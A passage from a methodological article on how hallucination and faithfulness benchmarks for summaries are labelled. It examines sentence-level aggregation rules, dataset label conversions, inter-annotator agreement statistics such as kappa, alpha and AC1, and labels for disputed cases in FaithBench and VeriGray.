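| It closed for repairs in 2021. | 1 |

The minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. An annotator who passes any mostly correct response would call this one faithful, while an annotator who follows the strict rule would not.

The mean depends on how the text is divided into units. If the model had put everything into one sentence, "It opened in March 2019 with 20 beds and closed for repairs in 2021", the mean over sentences would be 0 and the mean over atomic claims would be well above 0.5, while the minimum would be 0 in both cases.

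However, taking the minimum makes long responses more likely to fail. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a three-sentence response passes 86% of the time and a fifteen-sentence response 46% of the time. Checking errors add up in the same way, so a person or program that wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences would fail more than half of all fully supported fifteen-sentence responses.

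### How collections produce a yes or a no

Detectors are easier to compare if every test set has the same kind of label. *TRUE* (2022) therefore converted the labels in eleven existing datasets to binary ones, consistent or inconsistent with the source. The datasets include the model-written news summaries in SummEval and FRANK, the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues, the chatbot responses in BEGIN, and QAGS, from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020).

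| Dataset | Original judgements | Consistent in TRUE if | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 by three experts and five crowd workers | All three experts gave 5 | 81.6% |
| QAGS (CNN/Daily Mail part) | Three yes-or-no verdicts per sentence | A majority accepted every sentence | 48.1% |
| FRANK | Three annotations per sentence | A majority accepted every sentence | 33.2% |
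| BBC summaries | Three annotations per summary | A majority found no hallucination | 10.2% |
| BEGIN | One of five labels | The label was "entailment" | 33.7% |

The shares differ partly because the datasets cover different models and articles, but the rules also treat disagreement differently. A SummEval summary fails if even one expert gives it a 4, whereas in QAGS two annotators would outvote a third who objected. FaithBench goes further than SummEval and keeps the worst label any annotator gave.

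The label can also depend on whether annotators' votes are combined for each sentence or for the whole summary. Suppose three annotators read a three-sentence summary and each rejects a different sentence. Every sentence passes by two votes to one, so the summary is consistent under the QAGS rule, even though all three annotators found an error in it. Under the rule for the BBC summaries, each annotator judges the whole summary before the majority is taken, so the same opinions would make this summary inconsistent.

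The conversions can also change what a label means. Wang and colleagues scored each summary by taking the majority vote on each sentence and averaging the results. TRUE replaced the average with the strict rule. Wang and colleagues had also told annotators to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent, so some summaries may fail because of bad grammar. TRUE's conversion of BEGIN counts generic replies as inconsistent, although TRUE's own definition does not require support for chit-chat.

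Researchers still use these labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compares human labels with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, starting with TRUE's versions of SummEval and QAGS.

### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

Benchmarks that publish one label per response generally rest on the assumption that the label follows the strict rule. In August 2026, Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias* and concluded that human labels behave more like a mean.

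Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for single sentences, so they used five LLM judges: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each judge read the source and one sentence of a response at a time and answered 0 or 1. For every response, they then calculated the minimum and the mean of each judge's answers, and measured how well each correlated with the benchmark's label.

If annotators followed the strict rule and the judge made no errors, the minimum would have a correlation of 1 with the labels. The mean would correlate less well. For three-sentence responses in which 80% of sentences are faithful, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of 0.89. If the mean does at least as well as the minimum, the annotators cannot have been applying the strict rule.

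Real judges make errors, which lower the minimum's correlation more than the mean's. In the same example, if the judge is wrong about 15% of sentences, both correlations fall to about 0.55. At 20%, the mean's correlation is higher, at 0.46 against 0.44, even though the annotators are perfectly strict. The test therefore works only if the judge's error rate is below a threshold, which depends on the length of the responses and the share of faithful sentences. Zhang and colleagues calculated thresholds of 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, which mostly contains answers to questions. For DiverSumm, a set of longer summaries, and the summarization part of HaluEval, they found that judge errors alone could never put the mean ahead.

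As a separate check, they looked for responses that the benchmark labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. One annotator reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these responses per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Responses | Judges for which the mean did better | "Faithful" responses flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
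| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

HaluEval supplies 90% of the responses and a clear result for every judge, but its summarization labels came from the way the dataset was built, not from human annotators. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 news articles with their published reference summaries, assumed that the references were faithful, and had ChatGPT write a hallucinated version of each. Their human annotators labelled a different part of the benchmark, 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests. The 24 confirmed errors show that some reference summaries contain unsupported material, as the BBC ones did, but they aren't evidence of how annotators judge. Zhang and colleagues describe this construction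 in an appendix but still count HaluEval as evidence about human labels.

That leaves AggreFact-Other as the only benchmark on which all five judges favoured the mean, and the evidence there is weak. To estimate the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 responses from each benchmark. On AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge, which left 28 usable sentences. Llama's estimated error rate was 28.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 45%, so its true error rate could easily exceed the 32.2% threshold.

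The minimum and the mean differ only for responses that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences. The annotator found such a mixture in 4% of the AggreFact-Other sample, while the judges found one in 47% of the benchmark. The human figure is probably too low, since most responses had only about one usable sentence left, but the gap suggests that the judges were reacting to badly split text. Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum, which passes a response if even one sentence is faithful, and its results suggest the same. Nobody thinks annotators follow this rule, yet on AggreFact-Other it beat the minimum for all five judges and the mean for two.

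The results on the other two benchmarks are inconclusive. On AggreFact-CNN, the estimated error rates were 12% to 16%, just under the threshold of 17.5%, but all five confidence intervals extend above it, though the paper's main text says they don't. On DiverSumm, the mean did better for three judges when they answered yes or no, but for only two when Zhang and colleagues used the judges' confidence instead. A simulation in the paper shows that the gap between the correlations can be small even when many labels are biased. This is a fair reason not to declare these benchmarks free of bias, but it doesn't show that they are biased.

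The manual review is better evidence that the labels contain errors. Outside HaluEval, the reviewer confirmed 37 of 51 flagged sentences. In one, a summary put Barcelona six points clear when the source said the team was six games from the title. Other confirmed sentences are less convincing. At least three of the five on DiverSumm are boilerplate, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which an annotator might sensibly ignore. The reviewer was one of the paper's authors, and no second person checked the verdicts.

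Even a real error in a response labelled "faithful" doesn't show that the annotator averaged, because an annotator who overlooks a wrong sentence gives the same label as one who notices it and forgives it. The correlation test can't distinguish these two cases either. Annotators who sometimes miss errors are more likely to notice one in a response with four errors than in a response with only one, so their labels will partly follow the mean. Many of the labels were also not based on an overall impression. In AggreFact-CNN, 618 of the 1,017 labels come from datasets whose annotators marked individual errors or judged smaller units, and a fixed rule then produced the label for the summary.

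An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids some of these problems. It used 10,270 summary sentences that people had labelled one at a time, and split each into about five atomic claims. The mean again beat the minimum for every judge on both datasets. However, Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the judges' error rates on claims. When they reviewed 20 sentences that all five judges had faulted, they confirmed only nine errors. Several were easy to miss, such as "Resolution 20-0386" for 21-0386, or "unanimous support" where the source said only that "the ayes have it". The annotators seem more likely to have overlooked these errors than to have decided to let a mostly correct sentence pass.

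The FACTS judges may have correctly rejected some responses that were mislabelled "faithful".

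## How agreement between annotators is calculated

Benchmark designers usually check their labels by having several people label the same responses and measuring how often they agree, because there are no known correct labels to compare against. Most papers report a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance might produce. The same set of labels can score very differently depending on the coefficient, for example 0.29 on kappa and 0.91 on another measure.

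### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose two annotators each label the same 200 responses:

| | Second annotator: unfaithful | Second annotator: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: unfaithful | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| First annotator: faithful | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Percent agreement, *P*ₒ, is the share of responses that both annotators labeled the same way, here (4 + 180)/200, or 92%. Nearly all of this agreement is on responses that both annotators passed. If each had flagged 12 responses at random, they would still have agreed on about 177 of the 200, or 89%.

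Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from that 89% towards 100%:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. If the first flags a share *p*₁ of responses and the second a share *p*₂, then *P*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Here both shares are 0.06, so *P*ₑ is 0.887 and kappa is 0.29. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

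Fleiss's kappa works for any number of annotators, as long as every response gets the same number of votes. If *n* people vote on a response and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, the agreement on that response is the share of pairs of annotators who match:

Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Each response's score is the share of annotator pairs that agree, so three matching votes score 1 and a two-to-one split scores a third. *P*ₒ is the average score over all responses, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squared overall shares of the labels. Cohen's formula keeps the two annotators' rates separate, while Fleiss's pools them. In the example, both annotators flagged 12 responses, so pooling doesn't change the result and Fleiss's kappa is also 0.29.

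Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 8%. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 400 would differ, which is 11.3%, so alpha is 0.29 too. Alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the annotators' rates of flagging, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rate. If one annotator flags 60 of 100 responses and the other flags only 20 of those 60, Cohen's kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17.

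Alpha can be calculated when some votes are missing, because it uses the pairs of votes that exist for each response and skips any response with a single vote. It can also take the order of labels into account by giving each kind of disagreement a distance. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses as faithful, borderline or unfaithful. They agree on 80 (60 faithful, 10 borderline and 10 unfaithful) and disagree on 20. If alpha ignores the order, it is 0.61 when all the disagreements are near misses, with 10 between each pair of neighbouring labels, and 0.57 when they are all between "faithful" and "unfaithful". With squared distances, where a near miss counts 1 and a complete disagreement counts 4, alpha is 0.82 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses in a similar way.

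Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different *P*ₑ. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the general formula for *P*ₑ, which reduces to 2π(1 − π) for two labels, where π is the share of all votes that are "unfaithful". In the example, *P*ₑ is 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is exactly 1 minus the one in Fleiss's kappa: 0.113 against 0.887. As a label becomes rarer, one approaches 0 and the other approaches 1. They meet only when half the votes are "unfaithful", as in a second set of 200 responses where both annotators flag 92, each alone flags 8 more, and both pass 92:

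| | Rare hallucinations | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Responses flagged by both, out of those flagged by either | 4 of 20 | 92 of 108 |

### When hallucinations are rare

Statisticians call a low kappa alongside high raw agreement the "kappa paradox", but for faithfulness labels the low kappa is often reasonable. In the first set, the annotators agreed on only 4 of the 20 responses that either of them flagged. For anyone who wants to know which responses contain hallucinations, the kappa of 0.29 describes those labels more fairly than the raw agreement of 92%.

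Kappa can fall even when the annotators are equally careful throughout. Suppose that each of them, working independently, misses 20% of unfaithful responses and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. Only the share of unfaithful responses changes:

| Truly unfaithful | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | One annotator's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 94% |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 64% |
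| 3% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 0.8% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.89 | 11% |

These rates are realistic. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) used two sets of news summaries from AggreFact, one with 49% unfaithful and the other with 10%. The lowest rate, 0.8%, comes from Vectara's old leaderboard, where its detector gave that rate for o3-mini-high. At that level, one of these annotators would report a hallucination rate of 5.6%, seven times the true one, and nearly nine in ten of the flags would be mistakes. As the true rate falls, kappa falls because the labels get worse at picking out hallucinations, while percent agreement and AC1 rise.

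Annotators who were good enough for an older benchmark may therefore no longer be good enough as models improve. If a model rarely hallucinates, readers learn very little about it from a figure such as 90% agreement between annotators.

Rare labels also make kappa imprecise. In the 200-response example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.54, compared with 0.76 to 0.92 for the balanced set. Changing even one of the 400 verdicts would change kappa noticeably. It would drop to 0.22 if the first annotator withdrew one of the four shared flags, or rise to 0.36 if that annotator instead flagged a response that only the second had flagged.

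If one annotator flags nothing, kappa is 0, however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI harms on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. In the 200-response example, if the first annotator had passed everything, the two would have agreed on 94% of responses, but kappa would have been 0.

Kappa is undefined when neither annotator flags anything, because observed and expected agreement are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. This happened in *MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which compared an LLM judge with clinicians on reports about rare diseases. Neither the judge nor the clinician found a hallucination in any of 30 paired assessments, so the paper lists kappa as undefined and reports exact agreement of 1.00. Other qualities, such as factuality and omission, were scored on a 10-point scale and had weighted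 kappas of 0.69 to 0.76.

The 30 matching passes are some evidence that the judge doesn't raise false alarms, but they don't show whether it would detect a hallucination, because the clinicians found none. They also cover only 10 cases, each reviewed by three clinicians. Finding no hallucinations in 10 reports is compatible with a true hallucination rate as high as 26%.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had slightly more to work with. CARE is a system that marks doubtful sentences in medical summaries for a clinician to check. To test its labels, two clinicians independently annotated 46 documents from three collections. Each found between 2 and 32 hallucinated sentences per collection. Bedi and colleagues published the full counts, from which anyone can calculate percent agreement and AC1:

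| Source of the summaries | Sentences | Flagged by first / second / both | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 465 | 32 / 28 / 24 | 97% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Hospital records | 228 | 12 / 6 / 4 | 96% | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Radiology findings | 79 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 99% | 0.79 | 0.99 |

On the hospital records, both clinicians flagged only 4 of the 14 sentences that either had flagged. Of the three measures, only kappa reflects this disagreement. But kappa is less reliable in the last row, where its value of 0.79 depends on only three sentences. It would have been 0.49 if the second clinician had missed one more of them, and 1 if that clinician had caught all three.

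Bedi and colleagues also calculated F1 scores between the two clinicians. The scores depended heavily on which label counted as positive. They were 0.98 to 0.99 for "supported", mostly reflecting sentences that nobody doubted, but 0.44 to 0.80 for "hallucinated".

Agreement also fell when the clinicians' labels for sentences were combined into labels for whole documents. They agreed on 96% of the sentences about hospital stays but on only 10 of the 16 documents, because a single disputed sentence can change whether a document counts as containing a hallucination. A benchmark that applies the strict rule should therefore report agreement on whole responses as well as on sentences.

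### Should AC1 replace kappa?

Supporters of AC1 reasonably object that kappa is unstable in small, skewed samples. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, and recommended it for small samples with rare labels. Kappa can also fall below zero when raw agreement is high. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which has annotators rate legal information extracted by language models, relies on AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered ratings, because most of its ratings fell in one category and kappa varied widely.

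Alpha can also be alarmingly low when annotators give similar scores. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (January 2026), annotators rated written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha for coherence was −0.043, although the annotators' average scores differed by only 0.46 points and 92% of pairs were within one point. AC2 was between 0.653 and 0.877 across the qualities rated. Scores barely varied from one justification to the next, so the low alpha clearly doesn't mean that the annotators held opposite opinions, but it is a good reason not to use their scores to decide which justification is more coherent.

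An extreme example illustrates the case against AC1. If two annotators each flag 12 of 200 responses for hallucination and never flag the same one, kappa is −0.06 but AC1 is 0.86. AC1 would be about the same if each annotator picked 12 responses at random.

The two formulas model chance agreement differently. In kappa, an annotator who guesses still flags 6% of responses, so two guessers usually agree. In Gwet's model, annotators guess only on hard cases, and a guess is equally likely to be either label. If almost all the votes are "faithful", Gwet's formula treats nearly every case as easy and subtracts very little for chance. This may suit a set in which most responses are obviously fine, but it doesn't help show whether annotators find the same hallucinations.

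For this reason, Vach and Gerke say that switching from kappa to AC1 changes what is being estimated, so AC1 is not a drop-in replacement. *Multi-Label Agreement* also describes their argument. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that researchers cannot compare the two or interpret AC1 on a scale made for kappa. For example, an AC1 of 0.91 does not indicate better agreement than a kappa of 0.84.

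The best option is to publish the counts, as Bedi and colleagues did. With two annotators and two labels, a reader can calculate every coefficient here from four counts, and the overlap in flagged responses is easier to understand than any coefficient. If there is only room for a summary, percent agreement, kappa and AC1 together are more informative than one alone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports all three.

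### What the early datasets reported

Several datasets from 2020 and 2021 came with figures for how far their annotators agreed. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had crowd workers judge 4,942 summary sentences and name the type of each error. *SummEval* (2020) collected ratings of coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, and gave one agreement figure for each group of annotators. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes the later, three-label version of BEGIN. The table gives their figures alongside those from the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues and from QAGS, the dataset of Wang and colleagues:

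| Dataset | Agreement | Statistic | Unit | Labels | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC summaries | 0.67–0.73 | Fleiss's kappa | Word | Faithful, intrinsic, extrinsic | 3, trained |
| QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail part | 0.51 | Alpha | Sentence | Consistent or not | 3, crowd |
| QAGS, BBC part | 0.34 | Alpha | Sentence | Consistent or not | 3, crowd |
| FRANK | 0.58 | Fleiss's kappa | Sentence | Factual or not | 3, crowd |
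| FRANK, error types | 0.39 | Fleiss's kappa | Sentence that all three rejected | Eight categories | 3, crowd |
| SummEval, crowd | 0.49 | Alpha, squared distances | Summary | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 5, crowd |
| SummEval, experts, first round | 0.41 | Alpha, squared distances | Summary | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 3, expert |
| SummEval, experts, second round | 0.71 | Alpha, squared distances | Summary | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 3, expert |
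| BEGIN, later version | 0.7 | Alpha | Chatbot response | Supported, unsupported, generic | 3, trained |

These figures don't reliably rank the datasets, with the BBC summaries and BEGIN at the top and QAGS at the bottom, partly because their units differ. Maynez and colleagues counted words, and the average highlighted phrase in a model's summary was six to eight words long. Two annotators who highlight the same eight-word phrase therefore agree eight times, compared with once if they reject the same sentence.

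Agreement among the SummEval experts rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they reviewed their own scores. In the second round, they rechecked ratings that differed from a colleague's by more than two points, and could see the others' ratings. Some of the rise probably comes from corrected mistakes and some from experts moving towards each other, which *SummEval* acknowledges as a risk. *TofuEval* (2024), a dataset of dialogue summaries, reports kappas of 0.42 and 0.34 for factual consistency, calculated before a second review of the labels. Comparing 0.71 with 0.42 would therefore mostly compare agreement after a review with agreement before one.

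More labels give annotators more ways to disagree. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), three annotators compared summaries for factuality using four categories, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.309. On the comparisons where all three chose either "win" or "loss", it was 0.615. The second figure also leaves out comparisons that any annotator called equally good or bad, so it covers easier comparisons. The two FRANK figures have a similar problem, because Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement on error types only for sentences that all three annotators had rejected.

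Agreement also depends on the summaries being labelled. Wang and colleagues told workers to accept any sentence copied from the article, so summaries that copied heavily were easy to judge. Their BBC summaries copied less, and agreement on them was lower (0.34 against 0.51), even though the researchers had put the journalist's opening sentence back into each article so that workers could check more facts. FaithBench's alpha values are not comparable with these either, because its summaries are deliberately hard cases.

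Even a plain percentage can be misread. Pagnoni and colleagues report that 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. With three annotators and two labels, that figure cannot fall below 67%, because at least two of the three always agree. At 91%, all three agreed on about 73% of the sentences, and two annotators chosen at random agreed on about 82%.

### Agreeing is not the same as being right

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether different people give the same labels, but not validity, which is whether those labels capture what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For example, annotators who all reject false statements without checking the source could agree closely but still give the wrong labels for a test of faithfulness.

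In SummEval, crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did in their first round (0.49 against 0.41), but the crowd workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts' final scores. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities, and in one example they marked a factually correct summary as inconsistent because it repeated itself. They may have been judging how good each summary seemed overall.

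*Rating Roulette* (2025) calculated alpha separately for each quality. The experts reached 0.798 on consistency, the rating closest to faithfulness, but only 0.398 on relevance. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality. Alpha between the two groups was never above 0.247. The experts' ratings are the better choice for testing detectors, although three people with experience of writing about summarization can also make the same mistakes.

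FRANK's crowd workers did much better by this test, with the majority label from three workers matching one expert's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 on 201 items. Pagnoni and colleagues had given the workers a tutorial, required a score above 85% on a qualifying test, and kept checking them against planted errors. They credit the interface and instructions for the high agreement, and note that an earlier study by Falke and colleagues had reached only 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 with more than nine. A single expert is a weak standard, but the result suggests that the workers were answering the intended question.

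In the BBC study, Maynez and colleagues also asked annotators whether hallucinated summaries were true, and let them check Wikipedia and Google. Agreement was 0.88 to 0.91 on truth, compared with 0.67 to 0.73 on hallucination. A team that chose its labels to get the highest agreement could therefore end up with a benchmark that measures whether summaries are true instead of whether the supplied document supports them.

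### Are 0.67 and 0.8 good enough?

Researchers often judge an agreement figure by a fixed cut-off. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), for example, calls an alpha of at least 0.667 moderate and at least 0.8 strong, and reports 0.839 for factuality. On Landis and Koch's more detailed scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these boundaries were arbitrary.

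A kappa of 0.8 is much harder to reach when hallucinations are rare. If two annotators each flag 100 of 200 responses, they can disagree on 20 and still reach 0.8. If each flags only 12 of the 200, they can disagree on at most 4. The careful annotators in the earlier table, who miss a fifth of hallucinations and wrongly flag one faithful response in twenty, would fall short of even the lower cut-off of 0.67 at every hallucination rate in that table.

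Labels can also be useful when agreement falls below a cut-off. FRANK's 0.58 is below 0.67, but it measures agreement between individual workers, and the dataset uses their majority vote, which matched the expert well. For this situation, James points to k-rater reliability, which estimates how stable the combined label would be if another group of the same size did the work. He also cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and would compare a study with a replication of it. Klie and colleagues, whom he cites too, reviewed 591 datasets and found that many papers report kappa without considering rare labels or sample size.

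How much agreement a benchmark needs depends on how people will use its labels. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) therefore reports two measures. Alpha measures how reliable the judgements of individual summaries are. Split-half reliability measures how consistently the annotations rank models. To calculate it, researchers divide the annotations into two halves, rank the models with each half, and compare the rankings.

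Labels can be poor by the first measure and adequate by the second. The annotators in the earlier table would report hallucination rates of 5.6% for a model whose true rate is 0.8% and 7.3% for one whose true rate is 3%. Both figures are too high, but with enough responses the better model would still rank first, provided that the annotators make the same kinds of mistake on both. The first model's labels would be much less suitable for testing a detector, which would lose points for accepting the many faithful responses that an annotator had wrongly flagged.

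## Disputed cases: outside knowledge, inference and ambiguous wording

Two annotators can read the same source with equal care, follow the same instructions and still give a sentence different labels. One may know something that the other doesn't, or accept an inference that the other rejects. Most benchmarks report only the label chosen by majority vote or a final reviewer, but a few mark disputed sentences with extra labels or publish the votes. The way these sentences are counted can change a model's score substantially. On one set of hard articles, GPT-5's rate of unfaithful sentences is 6% if disputed sentences count as faithful and 22% if they count as unfaithful.

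### Why careful annotators disagree

A news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters gives its winner a green jacket see a paraphrase, while others see a claim that the article doesn't make. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue against the "generic hearer" in Rashkin and colleagues' definition, since annotators know different things. Bao and colleagues had run into the same problem in a pilot for FaithBench, because their annotators didn't know the European sports terms in many passages. They removed passages as a result, but the Nicklaus article remained.

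Annotators also differ in how much inference they allow. One FaithBench passage says that 23% of students at the University of Mississippi are minorities and that its international students come from 90 nations. A summary that says the university has "a diverse student body" draws a reasonable conclusion, but the passage gives only the numbers. In an invented example from *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, the source announces a street festival on two dates in February, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those dates. Most people would believe this, but the source doesn't mention closures.

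Sometimes the wording has two meanings. One summary in Ding and colleagues' collection says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the sentence is supported only if "in 2007" goes with "protests" rather than "relocated".

More careful reading won't settle cases like these, and may produce more of them, because careful annotators are more likely to notice the other meaning.

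### FaithBench's questionable and benign labels

FaithBench has two labels for disputed cases. "Benign" means that the text is clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. "Questionable" means that the verdict may depend on whom you ask. Everything worse is "unwanted". The paper illustrates the labels with short examples:

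| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | The train was late by 2 hours 45 minutes | It was late by almost 3 hours |
| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| Unwanted, contradicted | I ate the pizza | I tossed away the pizza |
| Unwanted, unsupported | I ordered a pizza from downstairs | The pizza is yummy |

These labels are hard to apply, even for the people who defined them. In one published example, the summary adds that *Finding Dory* is a film, which the passage never says, and the label is "benign". In another, the passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries in February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". This addition is labelled "unwanted" because the passage doesn't mention a disease. But the paper's definition of "unwanted" covers only additions that are not factual, and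 these were cases of COVID-19, so the label should also be "benign".

Eleven annotators worked on the benchmark, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, with two or three on each summary. They marked spans of words, and Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that the annotator had used anywhere in it, in the order consistent, benign, questionable, unwanted. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha for three groupings:

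| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent against unwanted | 0.748 |
| Consistent or benign against unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.58 |

The third category partly explains the last figure, but not the drop from 0.748 to 0.679, because both of those figures compare two categories. Some annotators apparently called an addition benign when others called it unwanted, as could happen with "the disease".

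All three figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. They first worked alone, and alpha in that round could be as low as 0. In the discussion, they were encouraged to keep their labels if they felt confident. Bao and colleagues take the low initial agreement as a sign of how easily even professionals miss hallucinations, though persuasion may also have helped raise agreement afterwards, as in SummEval's second round. Either way, 0.748 doesn't predict how well a new group of experts would agree if they worked alone, even on the clear labels.

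When testing detectors, Bao and colleagues count unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as not hallucinated. They report no alpha for this grouping, even though they use it to judge whether a detector is right.

The extra labels are useful for seeing how much a ranking depends on the disputed cases. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated, with its rank among ten models in brackets:

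| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1) | 52% (1) | 66% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2) | 54% (2) | 62% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4) | 62% (5) | 84% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5) | 59% (4) | 66% (2) |

Claude did slightly better than Gemini if only unwanted hallucinations count, and 18 points worse if benign ones count too. The percentages correspond to 61 summaries per model, so the small gap could easily be due to chance, but the large one probably isn't. Claude seems to have added true background more often than the others. Whether that is a fault depends on what the summary is for, and a benchmark with only two labels would have settled that question without showing it in the scores.

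### VeriGray's definitions

Ding and colleagues considered FaithBench's two labels too subjective and tried to replace them with conditions that an annotator can check. Their benchmark, VeriGray, reuses documents and summaries from FaithBench but not the labels, and adds summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. It contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences in total.

In the definitions, *D* is the source, *E* is knowledge about the world, *s* is the sentence, and *D* ⊨ *s* means that the source entails the sentence:

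| Label | Condition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in *s* | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but some part of *s* has no such equivalent | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together entail *s* | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | Under 1% |
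| Fabricated | *D* entails neither *s* nor its negation, and *D* and *E* together don't entail *s* | 12% |
| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | About 3% |

Sentences that state no fact, such as an offer to say more, get the label No-Fact.

The annotator follows a decision tree. If the sentence states a fact, the annotator first checks whether the source alone supports it and, if so, whether the support is explicit. If the source doesn't support the sentence, the annotator checks whether it contradicts it. If it does neither, the annotator searches the web and must either cite a reliable page that fills the gap or call the sentence fabricated. When a sentence has more than one plausible reading, the annotator goes through the tree for each and uses "Ambiguous" if the answers differ.

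The sentence about Nicklaus is Out-Dependent because a Wikipedia page is needed to connect it to the source. "It closed during the COVID-19 pandemic", from the clinic example at the start, is also Out-Dependent. "The repairs added eight beds" is Implicitly-Supported if it means only that the clinic had eight more beds afterwards, but Fabricated if it means that the new beds came from the repairs, so its label under the tree is Ambiguous.

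This improves on "a reader finds it acceptable" because another person can open the cited page and check, but the annotator still has to make some decisions. The definitions treat knowledge of language as part of the source, so an annotator doesn't need a web page to show that a bachelor is unmarried. But someone could argue that "wearing a green jacket" simply means winning the Masters, which would make the sentence about Nicklaus faithful.

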